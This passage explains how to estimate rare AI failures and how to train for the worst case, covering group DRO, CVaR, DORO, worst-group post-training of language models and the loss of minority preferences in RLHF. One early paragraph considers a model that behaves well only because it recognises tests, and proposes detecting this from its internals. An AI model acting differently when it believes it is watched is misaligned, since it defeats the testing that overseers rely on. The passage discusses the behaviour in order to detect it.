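The simplest version approximates the activity in each layer with a multidimensional bell curve, which requires knowing only the average activity and how its parts vary together.

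In the Center's example, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is active 1% of the time and they are independent, the probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure by sampling. But the result depends heavily on independence, since the probability would be 1% if all 20 features always occurred together.

Real networks often violate such simple assumptions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that activity inside language models contains extreme values, and that removing the correlations between features does not make them independent. It found that the resulting errors mostly made estimates of rare events too high.

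This approach might help with a model that behaves well because it recognises tests. Such a model would probably mistake a test for real use occasionally, perhaps once in a trillion queries. Testers would never see the mistake, but estimating its probability from the network's internals might show that the model is capable of deliberate harm. The estimate would only need to be accurate enough to distinguish that model from a harmless one.

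The approach is still mostly a research plan. The Center says its methods have not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments. The methods also require a program that can recognise a catastrophic output, and the Center does not know how to build one that is reliable enough.

### When real use differs from the tests

All these estimates assume that the tested queries resemble those the model will receive in use. Even the Alignment Research Center's calculation starts from an assumed distribution of queries.

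Suppose a model fails on 1% of one kind of query and on nothing else. If that kind makes up one in a million test queries, the overall failure rate is 1 in 100 million. If the developer then releases the model in a country where that kind makes up one in a thousand queries, the rate becomes 1 in 100,000, which is a thousand times higher, although more than 99.8% of the mix of queries is unchanged.

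Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two mixes of queries can be almost identical by two standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the number of uses is large enough. In the password game, choosing test queries only from the mildest group raised the squared forecast error from about 3 to 14. Training corrected the error about as well as before, but only because the researchers had samples of the queries the model would face in use.

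If only the mix of groups changes, the developer can use results by group to recalculate the overall failure rate from the new shares. The recalculated rate is only as reliable as the group results. A group that passes all ten of its tests could still have a failure rate as high as 26%. If that group grows from 0.1% of use to 5%, the most it could contribute to the overall failure rate rises from 0.026 to 1.3 percentage points.

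Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use or from a small trial release, then updating the forecasts as new queries arrive after the full release. This should work for gradual changes, such as more people asking for medical advice. It helps less against people who deliberately look for weaknesses, because they change their queries once they learn which ones the model refuses.

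## Training for the worst case instead of the average

A developer who knows how a model does on each group can recalculate its failure rate for a new mix of cases. It would be better to have a model that does tolerably well on any mix it is likely to meet. *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) trains for this directly, by minimising the loss under the least favourable mix within a stated set:

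min_θ max_{Q ∈ 𝒬} E_Q[ℓ(θ)]

As before, θ stands for the model's settings and ℓ for the loss on a case. 𝒬 is the set of mixes of cases that the developer allows, and E_Q[ℓ(θ)] is the mean loss when cases arrive in the mix Q. A model's worst mix is the allowed mix on which its mean loss is highest. Training looks for the model with the lowest mean loss on its own worst mix.

Useful choices of 𝒬 lie between two extremes. If 𝒬 contains only the training mix, the opponent has no choice and DRO is the same as average-loss training. If 𝒬 contains every possible reweighting of the data, the opponent can put all the weight on the single worst example.

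### Choosing which mixes to allow

The most direct choice is to divide the cases into named groups and allow every mix of them. The opponent then does best by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss, because an average of several group losses can't exceed the largest of them. The objective simplifies to

min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

where L_g is the mean loss on group g. Researchers call this *group DRO*. A group that makes up 0.1% of the data now matters as much as one that makes up 90%.

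Sometimes the groups come from existing records. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups medical cases by which combination of tests the doctors ordered. How common each combination is in the data depends on doctors' habits at the time, and those habits change.

If nobody has named the groups, the developer can instead protect every subgroup that makes up at least a share α of the cases. The worst such subgroup is the share α of cases with the highest losses, and its mean loss is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). Suppose that 95% of cases are common and have a loss of 0.1, while the other 5% are rare and have a loss of 2.0. The mean loss over all cases is 0.195. The worst tenth is half rare cases and half common ones, so its mean loss is 1.05. The worst twentieth contains only rare cases, so its mean loss is 2.0.

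These numbers come with a guarantee. Any group that makes up at least a tenth of the cases has a mean loss of 1.05 or less, whoever belongs to it. A smaller group might do worse. Computing CVaR doesn't require sorting the cases, because it also equals

min_η { η + (1/α) E[max(ℓ − η, 0)] }

With α = 0.1, the best η in the example is 0.1, and the formula gives 0.1 + 10 × 0.05 × 1.9 = 1.05. Gradient descent can adjust η along with the model's other settings.

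A *divergence ball* allows any reweighting of the examples that stays close enough to the training mix. Let r be an example's new weight divided by its old one. In the version based on the chi-squared divergence, the opponent may choose any weights for which half the mean of (r − 1)² is at most ρ. As long as no weight would have to go below zero, the worst-case loss is

mean loss + √(2ρ × variance of the loss)

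so training penalises a model for uneven losses as well as high ones. In the example, the variance is about 0.17. With ρ = 0.1, the opponent can raise the rare cases' share from 5% to about 15%, which raises the loss from 0.195 to 0.38.

Some of these ideas are already widely used under other names. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that several standard methods, including ridge regression and dropout, are equivalent to DRO with a particular set of allowed distributions.

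### The cost to average performance

In the earlier example with two slopes, a single slope w has a loss of (1 − w)² on the majority and (1 + w)² on the minority, and average-loss training gives w = 0.98 because the minority makes up only 1% of cases. Group DRO minimises whichever loss is larger. Any positive slope gives the minority a loss above 1, and any negative slope does the same for the majority, so the best choice is w = 0. Both groups then have a loss of 1, and the average loss rises from 0.04 to 1.

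A model with a slope of 0 always answers 0. It treats the groups equally by being useless to both. The developer can get something less extreme by limiting how large a share the opponent may give the minority:

| Largest minority share allowed | Slope | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss on the real mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (average-loss training) | 0.98 | 0.0004 | 3.92 | 0.04 |
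| 10% | 0.80 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.07 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.27 |
| 50% or more | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This is why a wide set of allowed mixes tends to produce an overly cautious model. If a driving system were trained as though half the water on roads were deep, and couldn't tell deep water from shallow, it would stop for every puddle. Which row of the table to use depends on how far the mix could really shift and how much harm each kind of error does.

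As before, the trade-off disappears if a marker lets the model fit a separate slope for each group. Both losses can then reach zero, and worst-case training only speeds this up. If the two groups have equal weight, the error in the minority's slope halves about every 7 steps instead of every 346.

Before accepting a large loss of average accuracy, a developer should check whether the groups truly conflict or the model lacks the information to tell them apart.

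### How group DRO works in practice

Calculating every group's loss after each change to a large model would take too long, so the usual algorithm updates the model and the group weights together:

1. Give each of the m groups a weight of 1/m.
2. Pick a group at random, with equal chances, and draw an example from it.
3. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size and the loss is the model's loss on the example.
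4. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they again add up to 1.
5. Change the model's settings by gradient descent on the example, with the size of the change multiplied by the group's weight.
6. Return to step 2.

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.1 and 2.0, and η is 0.1. If those losses stayed the same until each group had come up ten times, the second group's weight would be e^1.9, or about 6.7, times the first's, which is 87% of the total. In practice, the larger changes to the model should lower the second group's loss, and if the first group's loss becomes the higher one, the weight starts to move back.

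Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced this algorithm in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They found that an older version, which picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, was unstable in some settings. Their algorithm added less than 5% to the running time. They proved that it converges when the loss is bowl-shaped, but a neural network's loss isn't, so the evidence for networks comes from experiments.

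### The experiments that made group DRO known

Two of the three datasets were the bird pictures and celebrity portraits later used in the 2020 study of overparameterised networks. The third, MultiNLI, consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to judge whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nobody" are much more common in the contradictions, so a model can learn to treat them as a sign of contradiction. It will then tend to fail on pairs where the second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first.

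Sagawa and colleagues defined the groups by combining the right answer with the misleading feature. In the table, each pair of accuracies gives the average followed by the worst group:

| | Bird pictures | Portraits | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 4,795 | 162,770 | 206,175 |
| Smallest group | 56 (waterbirds on land) | 1,387 (blond men) | 1,521 (follows, with a negative word) |
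| Average-loss training | 97.3%, 60.0% | 94.8%, 41.1% | 82.5%, 65.7% |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 97.4%, 76.9% | 94.7%, 41.1% | 82.0%, 66.4% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2%, 86.0% | 91.8%, 88.3% | 81.4%, 77.7% |

With standard settings, group DRO helped on the bird pictures but hardly at all on the other two datasets. As in the 2020 study, the networks got nearly every training example right, even in the rarest group, so there was almost no loss left to reduce by reweighting the groups.

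Stopping training early prevents the network from memorising all the exceptions. It then still makes some errors on the training data, and the objective determines which ones. Group DRO with early stopping raised accuracy on the worst group by 12 to 47 percentage points compared with ordinary training, and lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 points.

Early stopping does not help by itself. With average-loss training, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 6.7% on the bird pictures and from 41.1% to 25.0% on the portraits. A strong penalty on large settings had a similar effect. With that penalty, worst-group accuracy on the portraits was 37.8% under average-loss training and 86.7% under group DRO. A developer who strengthens regularisation while still minimising the average loss may therefore make the neglect of rare cases much worse, and the average score will not reveal it. On the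 portraits, average accuracy with the strong penalty was 95.8%, the highest in the comparison.

This recipe is in some tension with Feldman's argument that a model needs to memorise single examples of rare kinds. Regularisation strong enough to make group DRO work may also stop the network from memorising useful examples that occur only once. The named groups here were fairly large, with at least 56 examples each, and the study did not measure what happened to rare kinds of case within them.

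Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. On the bird pictures, with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. A group of 56 gets ten times the adjustment of a group of 5,600, so training gives it more weight. This raised worst-group accuracy on the bird pictures from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. If C is too large, accuracy improves on the small groups but falls on the large ones.

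### Is simple rebalancing enough?

Drawing equally often from every group is easier than group DRO, since the weights never change. Sagawa and colleagues compared the two after searching for good settings for each method. These are the accuracies on the worst group:

| | Average-loss training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird pictures | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Portraits | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
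| Sentence pairs | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling achieved most of the improvement on the images, but on the sentences it did slightly worse than ordinary training. It seems to have overemphasised the rare group and harmed the others. Some groups are harder to learn than others, and a developer can't tell from a group's size how hard it is.

For a bowl-shaped loss, some fixed set of weights gives the solution with the lowest worst-case loss. In the two-slope example, equal weights do. But finding those weights generally requires solving the DRO problem first, and for neural networks suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues constructed a small example in which the best model has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while any fixed weighting gives a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

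Even so, equal sampling is a sensible first attempt when the groups are known and similarly difficult. If it brings the groups' results close together, group DRO may add little.

### When nobody has labelled the groups

Unlabelled groups are a particular problem for a service that keeps retraining on its own users' data. Hashimoto and colleagues studied this in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018). A group that gets poor results may use the service less. It then contributes less data, so the next version of the model serves it even worse.

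This can happen quickly in the two-slope model. Suppose the minority starts at 40% of users, the developer retrains the model every month, and 10% of each group's users leave per month for each unit of loss. With average-loss training, the first fitted slope is 0.2, which gives the minority a loss of 1.44 and the majority a loss of 0.64. After ten months, the minority makes up about 7% of users.

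With worst-case training, the slope stays at 0, both groups shrink at the same rate, and the minority's share remains 40%. But after ten months the service has 35% of its original number of users, compared with 47% under average-loss training.

Hashimoto and colleagues used a divergence ball, which needs no group labels. They proved that it limits the loss for every group above a minimum size at each round of training. Other researchers have tried simpler rules, such as training only on the examples with the largest losses in each batch, or having a second network sort the examples into groups. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) combined these two ideas in *Robust Debias* to reduce social stereotypes in BERT, an older language model, and reported a significant reduction with little loss of performance.

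Label-free methods may not be able to replace knowledge of the groups. Suppose two classifiers are each wrong on 5% of cases, but one makes scattered mistakes while the other fails on every member of one rare group. If the loss only counts wrong answers, the worst tenth of cases is half wrong for both, so CVaR scores both at 0.5. A divergence ball also gives them equal scores, because the opponent can move weight to wrong answers wherever they are.

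*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) describes the general result, which Hu and colleagues proved in 2018. When the loss depends only on whether each prediction is right or wrong, one classifier does better than another in the worst case over a divergence ball exactly when it does better on average, so both criteria favour the same classifier. Training normally uses a smoother loss that also depends on the model's confidence, so label-free DRO can still produce a different model from ordinary training. But any benefit to a particular group depends on its members having unusually high losses.

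Training without group labels also doesn't remove the need for them in testing. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, trained models without group labels but used a validation set with group labels to choose the best version of each model. They found no satisfactory way to choose without them among the methods they tried. Developers should therefore label at least a test set by group, even if labelling all the training data would cost too much.

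### Rare cases and bad data look alike

Statisticians have long used the word "robust" for nearly the opposite approach. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) explains that classical robust regression gives less weight to atypical data points, so that a few errors can't distort the result. DRO gives more weight to points with high losses. In the example where 5% of cases have a loss of 2.0, discarding the worst twentieth gives those cases zero weight and leaves an average loss of 0.1. CVaR for the worst twentieth gives them 20 times their normal weight, which results in a value of 2.0.

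Blanchet and colleagues trace the difference to when the problem occurs. In classical robust statistics, something has already corrupted the data before the developer sees it, and the task is to recover the clean version. In DRO, the data is sound but conditions may change after training. They write the two aims as

- DRO: min_θ max_{Q ∈ 𝒬} E_Q[ℓ(θ)]
- robust statistics: min_θ min_{Q ∈ ℛ} E_Q[ℓ(θ)]

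where ℛ is the set of plausible clean versions of the data. The statistician can afford the optimistic second "min" because the corruption is over and may be possible to undo.

Real datasets usually contain both genuine extremes and errors. For example, 10,000 thermometer readings from a town might average 12 °C and range from −9 °C to a genuine record of 41 °C. Adding one faulty reading of 60 °C would move the average by less than a hundredth of a degree. But the single temperature that minimises the largest error on any reading is the midpoint of the range, which the faulty reading would move from 16 °C to 25.5 °C. The genuine record should affect the answer, but the calculation treats it the same way as the fault.

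Zhai and colleagues found this problem when they trained a small network on COMPAS, a set of about 5,000 criminal records, to predict whether a person would reoffend within two years. Two DRO methods, CVaR and a chi-squared ball, did worse than average-loss training, even on the worst-served group, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The researchers then trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining data, both DRO methods became accurate and stable. When they reversed 20% of the labels in this cleaned data, average-loss training did only slightly worse, but the DRO methods did much worse.

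Their remedy, DORO, combines the two traditions. At each training step, it drops the small share ε of examples in the batch with the highest loss and applies DRO to the rest. Suppose 1% of cases have wrong labels and a loss of 5, another 5% are genuine rare cases with a loss of 2, and the rest have a loss of 0.1. The worst 5% of all cases then have an average loss of 2.6, and almost 40% of that comes from the wrong labels. If the top 1% is dropped, the worst 5% of the remaining cases are all genuine rare cases.

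The table compares accuracy on the worst group:

| Task | Average-loss training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| Blond hair in portraits | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| Toxic online comments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

CVaR alone helped only on the portraits, where it also reduced average accuracy from 95.0% to 82.8%. Group DRO, which uses named groups, reduced average accuracy much less on similar portraits. The comparison is loose because Zhai and colleagues used a different network and 16 overlapping groups. They also found that the best minimum share α was far larger than the true share of the smallest group, which was about 0.8% in the portraits. One version of DORO did best when α was 25%, so a developer can't simply set α to the share of the group that needs protection.

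DORO is no use to a group smaller than the share it ignores. If a deadly kind of case makes up 0.1% of the data and has the highest losses, ignoring the top 0.5% removes it completely. The theory reflects this. The proven limit on a group's loss can't fall below

3σ√(ε/(1 − ε))/α

where σ² is a cap on the mean squared loss. When the method ignores 1% of the data, this comes to about 3σ for a group that makes up a tenth of cases, but 30σ for a group that makes up a hundredth, which is too high to be useful. The experiments can't settle the matter either, because the groups they tested were broad ones, such as men and women.

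Other attempts make different assumptions about which data is believable. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) notes that the opponent in DRO typically makes outliers more extreme, but that the method resists outliers if the opponent may choose only distributions that satisfy reasonable assumptions. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (2023) lets the opponent shift every data point slightly and also assumes that a fixed fraction of the data may be completely wrong. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) proves a guarantee for named groups with arbitrary labels, but only for a single neuron. It also suggests using the same updates to choose the mix of text for training language models, which remains untested.

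All these methods need information besides the loss, since a valid rare example and an error can have exactly the same loss. Sometimes an expert can supply it by checking a short list of the examples to which DRO gives the most weight. Correcting the wrong labels on that list is safer than ignoring every example on it.

### Worst-case training for language models

In 2026 several teams applied group DRO to the *post-training* of language models, the stage that follows the initial training on large amounts of text. Much of this stage uses reinforcement learning. The model answers each question several times, a program scores the answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. GRPO, a popular method, compares each answer's score with the scores of the other answers to the same question.

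*Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems that GRPO causes for group DRO. First, GRPO's loss can be zero both when every answer is right and when every answer is wrong, so a task the model has mastered can look the same as one it always fails. The paper's method therefore sets the task weights using the scores instead of the loss. Second, a question teaches the model nothing when all its answers get the same score. If two tasks have equal weight, but 80% of the questions in one and 20% in the other teach nothing, the first task supplies only a fifth of the useful questions. The method therefore keeps drawing questions until the useful ones match the intended weights.

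They also found that strict worst-case training put nearly all the weight on whichever task was currently worst, and the model hardly practised Countdown, a number puzzle, after the first few steps. Their method therefore also considers how fast the model is improving on each task, and gives more weight to tasks where it performs poorly and is barely improving.

On models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, accuracy on the worst task was 16 to 28 percentage points higher than with standard GRPO and 6 points higher than with DAPO, a stronger method. Average accuracy remained competitive. In a test with three tasks, the model reached 50% accuracy on its worst task in half as many training steps.

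Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, aimed for a method that developers could add to an existing training program. It keeps a running estimate of the loss on each source of data and adds a bonus for sources it hasn't sampled recently, because those estimates may be out of date. It then draws the next batch from the source with the highest total. The table compares this with sampling all the sources equally. Each pair of figures gives the accuracy on the worst source followed by the average:

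| Type of training and model | Equal sampling | Worst-source sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating good answers, Qwen2.5 7B | 27.2%, 39.4% | 28.5%, 37.9% |
| Imitating good answers, Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1%, 26.0% | 24.2%, 25.3% |
| Learning from preferences, Qwen2.5 3B | 76.8%, 80.5% | 79.3%, 81.6% |
| Learning from preferences, Llama 3.2 3B | 73.8%, 81.1% | 77.4%, 81.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on puzzles, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18.9%, 29.0% | 21.8%, 28.7% |
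| Reinforcement learning on common sense, GLM4 9B | 77.9%, 84.1% | 84.9%, 87.7% |

The worst source improved in all six comparisons, by between 1 and 7 points. The average fell in three of them, by at most 1.5 points, and rose in the other three. The method added no measurable time to each training step. Typically, a different source became the worst 20 to 40 times in every 1,000 steps, which suggests that weights chosen once at the start would soon be out of date.

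Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, grouped mathematics questions by how often the model had recently solved them, and put more weight on the harder groups. They measured the chance that at least one of eight attempts at a question was right. It rose from 51% to 56% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 56% to 64% for one with 4 billion, and from 62% to 68% for one with 8 billion. These results come from the best point in each training run, so they may be slightly too high.

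Panaganti and colleagues got similar gains by changing the number of attempts instead of the weights. To minimise random noise in training for a fixed total number of attempts, the attempts per question should be proportional to the square root of the variance. A group of questions with four times the variance should therefore get twice as many attempts per question. Questions that the model almost always solves need few attempts.

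These improvements are real, but they provide little evidence about rare cases, because the groups were broad tasks, sources of data or levels of difficulty. Grouping questions by difficulty doesn't isolate the rare ones, since a common type of question can be hard and a rare one easy. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems. The studies do show that developers can add worst-case training to modern methods with little extra computation. Whether it would protect a group that makes up one in 10,000 questions remains to be tested.

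### What reweighting cannot fix

Group DRO protects the groups that the developer names. Sagawa and colleagues' additional experiments suggest that these groups need not be exactly right, and developers can use methods for finding hidden groups to look for new ones. But if patients without a chest drain are spread evenly across the named groups, each group's average can look good while the model misses most of their collapsed lungs.

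A group can also have a high loss because its cases are unpredictable. Suppose the lowest possible loss is 1.0 for group A and 0.1 for group B, and the model's loss is now 1.0 on A and 0.9 on B. Group DRO puts its weight on A, where no improvement is possible. Arjovsky describes a version that first subtracts a baseline from each group's loss. With the lowest possible losses as baselines, A scores 0 and B scores 0.8, so training focuses on B. The developer has to estimate these baselines, and if the estimate for a group is too high, the method will neglect that group while appearing to treat it fairly.

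Group DRO's objective also leaves out how much harm errors cause. It doesn't give a deadly kind of case less weight for being rare, but it may still favour a group whose errors are harmless if that group's loss is slightly higher. Multiplying each group's loss by the estimated harm of its errors fixes this in principle. The group with the most harmful errors can then dominate the training, so a mistaken estimate matters more than it would in an average.

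Privacy protection can cancel most of the extra weight that group DRO gives an example. Private training methods limit how much any one example can change the model, to hide whether a particular person's data was in the training set. Suppose the limit is 1 and an example from a small group would normally cause a change of 0.8. If group DRO multiplies this by 20, the change would be 16, but the limit reduces it to 1. The example then has 1.25 times its normal influence instead of 20 times.

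*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) avoids much of this problem by drawing more examples from the group and adjusting the limit to match. The method did substantially better on the worst-performing group than earlier private methods, with no loss of average accuracy. However, a group's maximum contribution under such a scheme is roughly proportional to its size, so larger groups can still overwhelm an extremely small one.

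The hardest limit is that weights can only change the importance of what is in the data. Arjovsky gives an example with two clues to an answer Y. The first clue, X₁, causes Y and always predicts it moderately well. The second, X₂, is an effect of Y and equals βY plus a little noise, where β depends on the setting. The training data comes from two settings, with β = 10 and β = 20. X₂ is the better clue in both, so a model trained on any weighted combination of the two settings will rely on X₂.

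The best model for either setting multiplies X₂ by between 0.05 and 0.1 and almost ignores X₁. In a new setting where β is −200, its predictions would be about 10 to 20 times too large and have the wrong sign. Group DRO can't prevent this, because it only considers mixes of the two training settings, and even the least favourable mix doesn't include the new one. Arjovsky's alternative is to look for inputs whose relationship to the answer is the same in every training setting. This would rule out X₂, since β changed from 10 to 20, but it requires data from settings in which the unreliable relationships differ.

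Sets based on distance let the opponent alter each example a little, so they include some cases that are not in the data. This can protect an image classifier against changes too small for a person to notice. It helps much less with a cow on a beach when all the training pictures show cows on grass, because changing the background alters most of the pixels.

In the weather experiment, likewise, reweighting the remaining storms could not have replaced the strong cyclones that the researchers removed. A developer who expects a case that is missing from the training data has to collect examples of it, simulate them, or give the system a safe way to stop.

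## Keeping minority preferences when models learn from human feedback

Sometimes the rare cases are people whose values or needs differ from the majority's. Their choices may be in the training data, but a developer who wants a single model has to combine them with everyone else's. The usual way of doing this can produce a model that almost never expresses a view held by one person in five.

### From people's choices to a model's answers

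Many developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer then fits a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score r, so that the formula

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

predicts the raters' choices as well as possible. Next comes reinforcement learning, with the reward model scoring the language model's answers. A model trained on the score alone tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so the developer subtracts a penalty for departing from the starting model and maximises

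average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where β is the penalty weight and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' probabilities. In the ideal solution, each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β).

Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A and 20% prefer B. The ratio is 4 to 1, so the fitted reward gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the odds of A over B after training are 4^(1/β) to 1. The table also shows a nearly even split:

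| Penalty weight β | How often B appears, raters split 80/20 | How often B appears, raters split 51/49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 45% |
| 0.1 | about once in a million | 40% |
| 0.01 | practically never | 2% |
| 0 | never | never |

The reward model represents the raters perfectly in every row, so the last step causes all the loss of minority preferences. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of loss to the objective itself. Average reward is highest when the model always gives the top-scoring answer, and the penalty only weakens that tendency.

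*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) describes a hypothetical survey on income inequality in which four policies get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the votes, and a hypothetical model that gives the first policy a probability of 99%. Under the same formula, a penalty weight of 0.2 is enough to produce that result if the model starts with equal probabilities for all four policies.

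A weight of 1 preserves the raters' proportions only if the starting model is neutral. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, showed that any initial bias carries over. If the starting model gives B only 1% of the time, the odds against B after training are 99 × 4, or 396 to 1, and B appears 0.25% of the time. They called it *preference collapse* when the minority's answer practically disappears. In their tests on two small language models, the starting model often gave nearly all the probability to one of two sampled answers, while the reward model was more evenly divided.

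Their remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for variety, so that the ideal probabilities match the reward model's preferences whatever the starting point. The first version rewarded variety among all possible strings of text, most of which are meaningless, and one model began to produce gibberish. Xiao and colleagues then limited the bonus to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model. This reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29% in one model and 41% in the other. They measured the match with the reward model, not with people, and the method can't recover a preference that the reward model failed to learn.

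Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, let the developer choose the mix of perspectives directly. In their theory, each perspective's share is proportional to

(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1−α) × (target share)^α

where α runs from 0 to 1 as the developer enforces the target more strictly. If ordinary training leaves B at one in a million and the target is 20%, setting α to 0.5 raises B only to about one in 2,000. With α at 0.9, it reaches 7%. A mild correction therefore does little once a view has almost vanished.

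### Variety and conflict

Preference collapse can reduce variety or override people's needs. If someone asks for a drink suggestion, coffee and tea are both acceptable, so a model that always suggests coffee does little harm to any one person, though people see less variety across millions of conversations. Overriding a need is worse, for instance when the model gives a vegan a recipe with meat in it.

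Restoring the raters' proportions helps with variety but not much with conflict. Suppose 80% of users need answer A and 20% need B:

| What the model does | Majority who get their answer | Minority who get theirs | All users who get theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives A | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Gives A 80% of the time, at random | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| Gives each answer half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
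| Asks what the user needs | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model that copies the proportions of preferences in its feedback still fails the minority four times out of five, and it now fails some of the majority too. Asking users what they prefer works much better, because their answers let the model tell the groups apart. But some decisions apply to everyone. A forum that uses a model to remove abusive posts needs one policy on a word such as "queer", which some people use as a slur and others have reclaimed.

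Always giving A is best for the average user, but giving each answer half the time is best for the worse-off group. An optimiser can find the best model for either objective, but it can't determine which objective to use. That is a moral question, because it means deciding how much one person's unmet need should count against other people's convenience.

The data may not contain the information needed to weigh a minority's preferences against a majority's. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that a choice between two answers records neither the reason for a preference nor its strength. Suppose that answer A is worth 1 unit to each member of an 80% majority, answer B is worth 10 to each member of the 20% minority, and neither is worth anything to the other group. Always giving A produces an average benefit of 0.8, while always giving B produces 2. The choices do reveal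 a little about strength, because people with mild preferences choose less consistently. By the reward model's formula, the majority would pick A 73% of the time and the minority would almost always pick B. A would still win 58% of the comparisons, and with a weak penalty for departing from the original model, the trained model would nearly always give A.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines a model's *distortion* as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the model delivers. In this example, the best achievable average is 2 and a model that always gives A delivers 0.8, so its distortion is 2.5. Siding with the majority can therefore be a mistake even for a developer who cares only about average benefit.

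Voting theory offers no perfect formula either. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies two theorems to human feedback. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions, such as letting no one person dictate the result and ranking two options without regard to a third. Amartya Sen proved that a rule that always respects unanimous preferences can guarantee at most one person control over their own private affairs. Sensible compromises are still possible, but people have to decide which condition to relax.

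### Training for the worst-served group

A reward model can also lose a minority's preferences before the language model is trained on it. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved that a single reward model leaves each sufficiently distinctive group with a shortfall of at least a constant times

ε(1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the raters and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. They then trained reward models on two simulated groups with opposing preferences, in different proportions:

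| Majority to minority | Accuracy on the majority's choices | Accuracy on the minority's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

Most of the damage had happened by the time the majority outnumbered the minority 2 to 1, so a group doesn't have to be very rare to lose out. At 10 to 1, the reward model predicted the minority's choices worse than a coin toss would.

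The paper's remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, trains several reward models. It assigns each rater to the model that best predicts their choices, refits each model on its own raters, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off, which applies worst-case training to groups of people.

In the first test, 80% of simulated raters preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long-winded reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two preferences were compatible, so ordinary RLHF did not have to neglect the minority's preference to satisfy the majority's.

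The second test used a larger model and three pairs of opposing preferences, with GPT-4 acting as both the raters and the judge. After ordinary training on a 10-to-1 mix, the model beat its starting version in 54–56% of comparisons for the majorities but only 45–46% for the minorities. With MaxMin-RLHF, it won 54–60% for every group. Each figure comes from only 50 prompts, so its margin of error is about 14 points, although the pattern was the same for all three pairs. *MPO* (2025) reports that the method takes a lot of compute and can be unstable to train.

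In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. (Their method is abbreviated GRPO, but it is unrelated to the reinforcement learning method of the same abbreviation that other researchers have combined with group DRO.) They included the group's name in each prompt and minimised the loss of the worst-served group. The model can therefore give different groups different answers, so it can protect one group's preferences without overriding another's.

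In tests on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a model with 2 billion parameters, the method reduced loss and raised accuracy for the country where the model did worst, and narrowed the gap between countries, compared with ordinary preference training. The method offers little advantage when the groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn. The training also treated each country's most popular answer as the right one, so it did not protect minority preferences within each country.

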